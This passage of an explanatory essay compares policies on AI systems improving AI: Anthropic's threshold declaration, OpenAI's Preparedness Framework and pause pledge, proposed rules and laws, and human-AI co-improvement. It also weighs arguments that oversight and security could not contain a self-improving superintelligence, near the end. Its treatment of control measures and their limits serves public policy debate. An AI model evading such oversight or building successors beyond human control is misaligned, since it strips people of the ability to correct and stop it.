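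On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier Anthropic had written that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. An alarm based on expectations is more useful than one triggered only after the dangerous model exists, but the policy did not require Anthropic to take any AI agents off its research.

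OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is stricter as written. OpenAI may keep developing a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, but may not deploy the model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. A company that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but be far from OpenAI's.

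Nolan reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the Critical level until it can build better controls. This is a conditional ban in form, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the level and whether the new controls are good enough. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI's response to its models' hacking skills suggests how such a pledge might work for self-improvement. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company called its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. But its summer pause lasted only weeks before it resumed building more capable models.

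Anthropic's current rule requires the company to add safeguards but lets the research continue. OpenAI's rule could stop the research, but only for as long as OpenAI thinks necessary. A law could turn either rule into a conditional ban by letting an outside regulator decide when work may resume, as Khanna's bill would.

Some thresholds are not about a company's own research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind describing the risk as the misuse of models that can speed up AI progress. Safeguards against misuse might keep thieves and rogue employees away from such a model while still letting authorised staff use it to build the next one.

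The AI researcher Jeremy Howard has suggested a simpler rule (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company with the top-ranked model would not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard reasons that the frontier would then stop advancing, but this doesn't follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rule would, however, stop the leader from using its best model to pull further ahead. That effect matters more to Howard, who opposes slowing self-improvement and would rather open it to everyone.

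### Research by people and AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster propose that developers stop trying to remove people from AI research and instead build AI that is good at working with them, an approach they call co-improvement. Developers made models better at coding by testing and training them on it. They could do the same for collaboration, with tests of how well a model helps a researcher choose a problem, design an experiment or understand why one failed.

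Weston and Foerster expect AI research to be faster and safer if people and AI do it together. They argue that people and AI are good at different things and that AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself unaided. A person who takes part at every step can also notice when the research is heading in a bad direction.

The claim about safety is more convincing than the claim about speed. Working with an agent gives a researcher a much better chance of understanding a new method than approving the finished result does. But involving people will be faster only while they contribute something that AI can't. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. A company in a race would be tempted to drop the human reviewer, and Weston and Foerster propose no rule against that.

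They also concede that co-improvement, if it succeeds, would end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, just as autonomous self-improvement would. People would, however, have had more chances to guide it along the way. The Beijing red line could permit this arrangement, which includes both human approval and assistance. ControlAI's 2024 rule would forbid it, because the AI would be helping considerably to build its successor.

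### Why supporters of a ban want more

Supporters of a ban object that none of these measures would stop AI from being used to improve AI. A company could report its figures, keep perfect logs and have a researcher work beside every agent, and each model would still help to build a more capable one. Soares doubts that security measures could contain a self-improving superintelligence, or that more oversight would solve the problem. David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it is "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that isn't clearly aligned.

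The objection holds for reporting, Anthropic's safeguards and co-improvement, none of which would stop any automated research. It is weaker against a verified international slowdown or OpenAI's pledge, since either could halt the loop if someone applied it in time. Supporters of a ban have good reason to doubt that anyone would, because the decision would fall to companies racing each other or to governments that want their own companies to win.

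A ban would need much of the same preparation, however, including logs, auditors and ways for rival countries to check on each other. Governments could build these while they debate a ban. They may be able to measure the danger before restricting AI research if that research speeds up gradually over several years, but if it speeds up tenfold within months of the first clear signs, it would be too late to start negotiating then.
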